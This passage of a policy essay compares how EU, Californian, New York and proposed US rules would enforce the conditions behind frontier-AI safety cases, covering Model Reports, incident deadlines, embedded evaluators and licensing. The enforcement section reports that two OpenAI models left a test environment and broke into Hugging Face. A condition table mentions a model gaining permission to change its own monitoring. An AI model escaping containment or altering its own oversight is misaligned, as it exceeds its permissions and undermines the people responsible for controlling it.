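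A software company building a symptom checker would therefore receive the usage policy, but not necessarily the assumptions in the developer's safety case, because the list doesn't include them. If the developer's tests assumed that the model could never write to patient records, the company might learn this only by asking about it. Rail engineers have to show that they have either met each condition from a supplier or passed it on, but Article 53 has no equivalent requirement.

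### Conditions that would undo the justification

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments for developers who sign it. Its most relevant chapter applies to models whose capabilities could create "systemic" risks across the EU, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

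A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must justify why the systemic risks are acceptable, list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold", and explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model.

Each condition on this list states the opposite of a safety case assumption. For example, the assumption "only approved organisations have access" becomes the condition "someone outside the approved list gains access". To comply, a developer must write down what its safety case depends on, which is more than Article 53 requires it to tell its customers.

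The wording of the requirement is loose, however. All four of these invented entries would seem to satisfy it:

| Condition that would undo the justification | Could an inspector tell that it had occurred? |
|---|---|
| The safeguards become much less effective | No, because it gives no measure or threshold |
| More than 10 of 1,000 standard harmful requests get through in a weekly test of any access route | Yes, from the test results |
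| The model gains permission to change its own monitoring | Yes, from permission records |
| A foreign state steals the weights | Perhaps only months later |

Elsewhere, the code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, but it doesn't require these conditions to be measurable. It also doesn't require developers to name someone to monitor each condition or to set a deadline for responding. ONR would probably return the first entry for revision.

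A list of foreseeable conditions also can't cover unforeseen events. Samwald and colleagues therefore add other reasons to update the report, including a serious incident, a near miss, a new tool, a material change in how people use the model, or a discovery that undermines the original tests. Even if none of these occurs, the developer must generally send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months.

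### When one of the conditions occurs

The developer must then reassess the risks and update its Model Report. If the developer made the change, for example by connecting the model to a new tool, it must finish this work before releasing the change. If the change came from outside, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish, and then five business days to give the AI Office the approved update.

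Suppose a new jailbreak pushes the weekly test past its threshold. If the developer takes two weeks to notice and six to reassess the risks, the AI Office might not hear about the jailbreak until nine weeks after it appeared. It would hear sooner only if serious harm followed. The code's deadlines for a first incident report run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

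It is less clear whether the model has to come off the market during those nine weeks. Signatories commit to offering a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, so one can argue that a failed justification leaves them with no basis for continuing. But the developer makes that determination, and it must restrict or withdraw the model only "as necessary". It could conclude that the risk is still acceptable for some other reason and keep offering the model. This reading seems closer to the text. By contrast, a nuclear operator in the same position has a list of required actions with a time limit for each.

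Breaking the code also does not in itself break the law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the Act, though under the code's own wording adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Either way, to fine a developer that ignored one of its listed conditions, the European Commission would have to show that the developer breached the Act itself, most likely the general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Model Report it ignored would be evidence of that breach.

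Article 93, a little-noticed provision, could do better. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk while discussing that risk with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding by decision. A promise to keep the weekly test result below its threshold, and to close any route that fails, would then work much like an American technical specification. The Office can start such a discussion when it is considering whether to demand measures, so this is a remedy for a suspected problem, not a routine step before release.

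### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office began by requesting information from companies. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and writes that developers of models with systemic risk received further requests about their safety duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and counts more than 30 companies. The Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and downstream providers.

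Pressure grew after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao [高], 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but in July the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on these models.

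On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with specific incidents. These steps are requests and warnings, and they don't show whether the Commission would act because a condition in a Model Report had occurred.

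### Promises that California and New York enforce

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws.

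California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, as the trade association CCIA notes. New York's original bill would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final maximums are $1 million and $3 million. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million. A state lawsuit could still hurt the developer's reputation, and a court might count a long lapse as many violations.

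Both states bind a developer to a document it wrote itself, as Britain's Licence Condition 23 does for nuclear companies. But according to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a nuclear company's safety case must also be adequate. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework has to cover but sets no comparable standard for how strict the framework must be.

A law that enforces only what companies promise gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A developer that promises to test its classifiers on every access route each week breaks its framework if it skips a month, but one that promises to test them "as appropriate" has probably still complied. Developers can also change their frameworks to relax limits they find inconvenient. California requires them to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but not to get approval.

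Outsiders may never discover that a developer has breached an operating condition. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but removed the requirement before their bills became law. Illinois kept it in SB 315, which CSIS describes as a hard obligation. The Illinois requirement could also affect practice elsewhere, because developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

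#### Federal pressure on the states

The federal government has opposed these laws but has not overridden them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so any federal override would have to come from Congress or a court.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, leading developers would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. If a similar bill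 passed, developers would lose some of their duties under state law, but auditors would check the remaining ones. That might be a good trade for a safety case if the audits covered the conditions it depends on.

Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' gains in the November midterms won't end the variation between states but could lead to a federal standard.

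### Inspectors inside the companies

Some developers have begun to give outside organisations internal access, though no law requires it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic likened them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

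The table compares these arrangements with the access that the EU code promises to outside evaluators after a model's release.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Outside evaluators under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Much of what employees can see | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | The most capable released versions, their written reasoning, and versions with the fewest safeguards |
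| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | The developer can delay findings for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |
| Basis of the access | Anthropic's agreement | OpenAI's agreement | A code the developer chose to sign |

METR's first results show how much the redactions matter. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which an outsider with only the published report could hardly have established.

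However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the public must trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of what supports it. Letting a regulator read the unredacted version would reduce the problem without giving the evidence to competitors.

A bank examiner also works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it does. METR can report that a monitor was off for a month, but it can't suspend the model or impose a fine. Embedded assessors could do the checking that SB 53 lacks, and a state attorney general could seek penalties. The assessors would need a right to report breaches to the state, and the developer's framework would have to be specific enough for them to tell when the developer had breached it.

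### Licensing frontier models

A licence would let a regulator refuse permission before release and write the conditions itself. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but CSIS found that the strictest proposals have since failed in US states while milder ones became law.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would prohibit developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. In spring 2026, after the restricted release of Mythos Preview, the White House considered requiring models with serious security implications to go through a process that proved them safe, but the order it issued in June made early government access voluntary.

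Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A developer whose safeguard was off for 90 days could be fined up to $22.5 million, so it would have a reason to repair the safeguard quickly.

The government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without a licensing law. A licence could have specified beforehand which kinds of jailbreak justified stopping them, which is an argument for licensing that its opponents tend to overlook.

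#### Speed

The usual objection is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with compulsory disclosure for this reason. Fable 5 returned to the public with a new classifier 19 days after the government's order. The licence amendment at Millstone took about four months, and a similar wait would have kept Fable 5 offline or left the weaker classifier running.

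This objection is strong against licences that specify every technical detail. It is weaker against a licence that lets developers tighten safeguards immediately and requires approval only to loosen them, much as California's robotaxi permits make it easier to add a weather restriction than to remove one. The regulator could also approve kinds of change and the tests for them in advance, as the FDA does for medical AI. But a new classifier can block one attack better and another worse, so someone would still have to decide whether the change counts as tightening or loosening.

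#### Capacity

A regulator also needs people who understand the models. Suppose ten developers each have three licensed models, and each model has six access routes with six conditions per route, for a total of 1,080 conditions. If an inspector takes a day to check a condition, and every condition needs a check each quarter, the work takes 4,320 days a year, or about 20 full-time inspectors, which governments can afford.

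Finding 20 people who could tell when a developer's answer was wrong would be harder. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards because they hold much of the technical expertise. Governments also compete with developers for staff. One of the guide's writers has since joined California's emergency services office, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. In the EU, national authorities will do much of the work on high-risk systems, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for AI enforcement.

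#### The wrong limits

Regulators might also set the wrong conditions. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. Suppose a licence capped each account at three answers a day on sensitive biology, because experts judged in 2026 that a novice couldn't use more. If a year later novices had AI agents that could work through 300, the developer might comply while the risk rose. Compliance could make matters worse if officials took it as proof of safety. Conditions could also stay stricter than necessary, as when the American clozapine programme kept requiring monthly reports from patients who had taken the drug safely for years.

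Tying each limit to a current safety case would reduce this danger. A licence could, for example, expire every six months, the interval at which the EU code already calls for updated Model Reports. To renew the licence, the developer would have to support each limit with new evidence. If the renewal were late, the developer should lose permission to offer the model, and the limit should stay in force. Otherwise a developer could escape a limit by waiting for an overworked regulator to miss a deadline.
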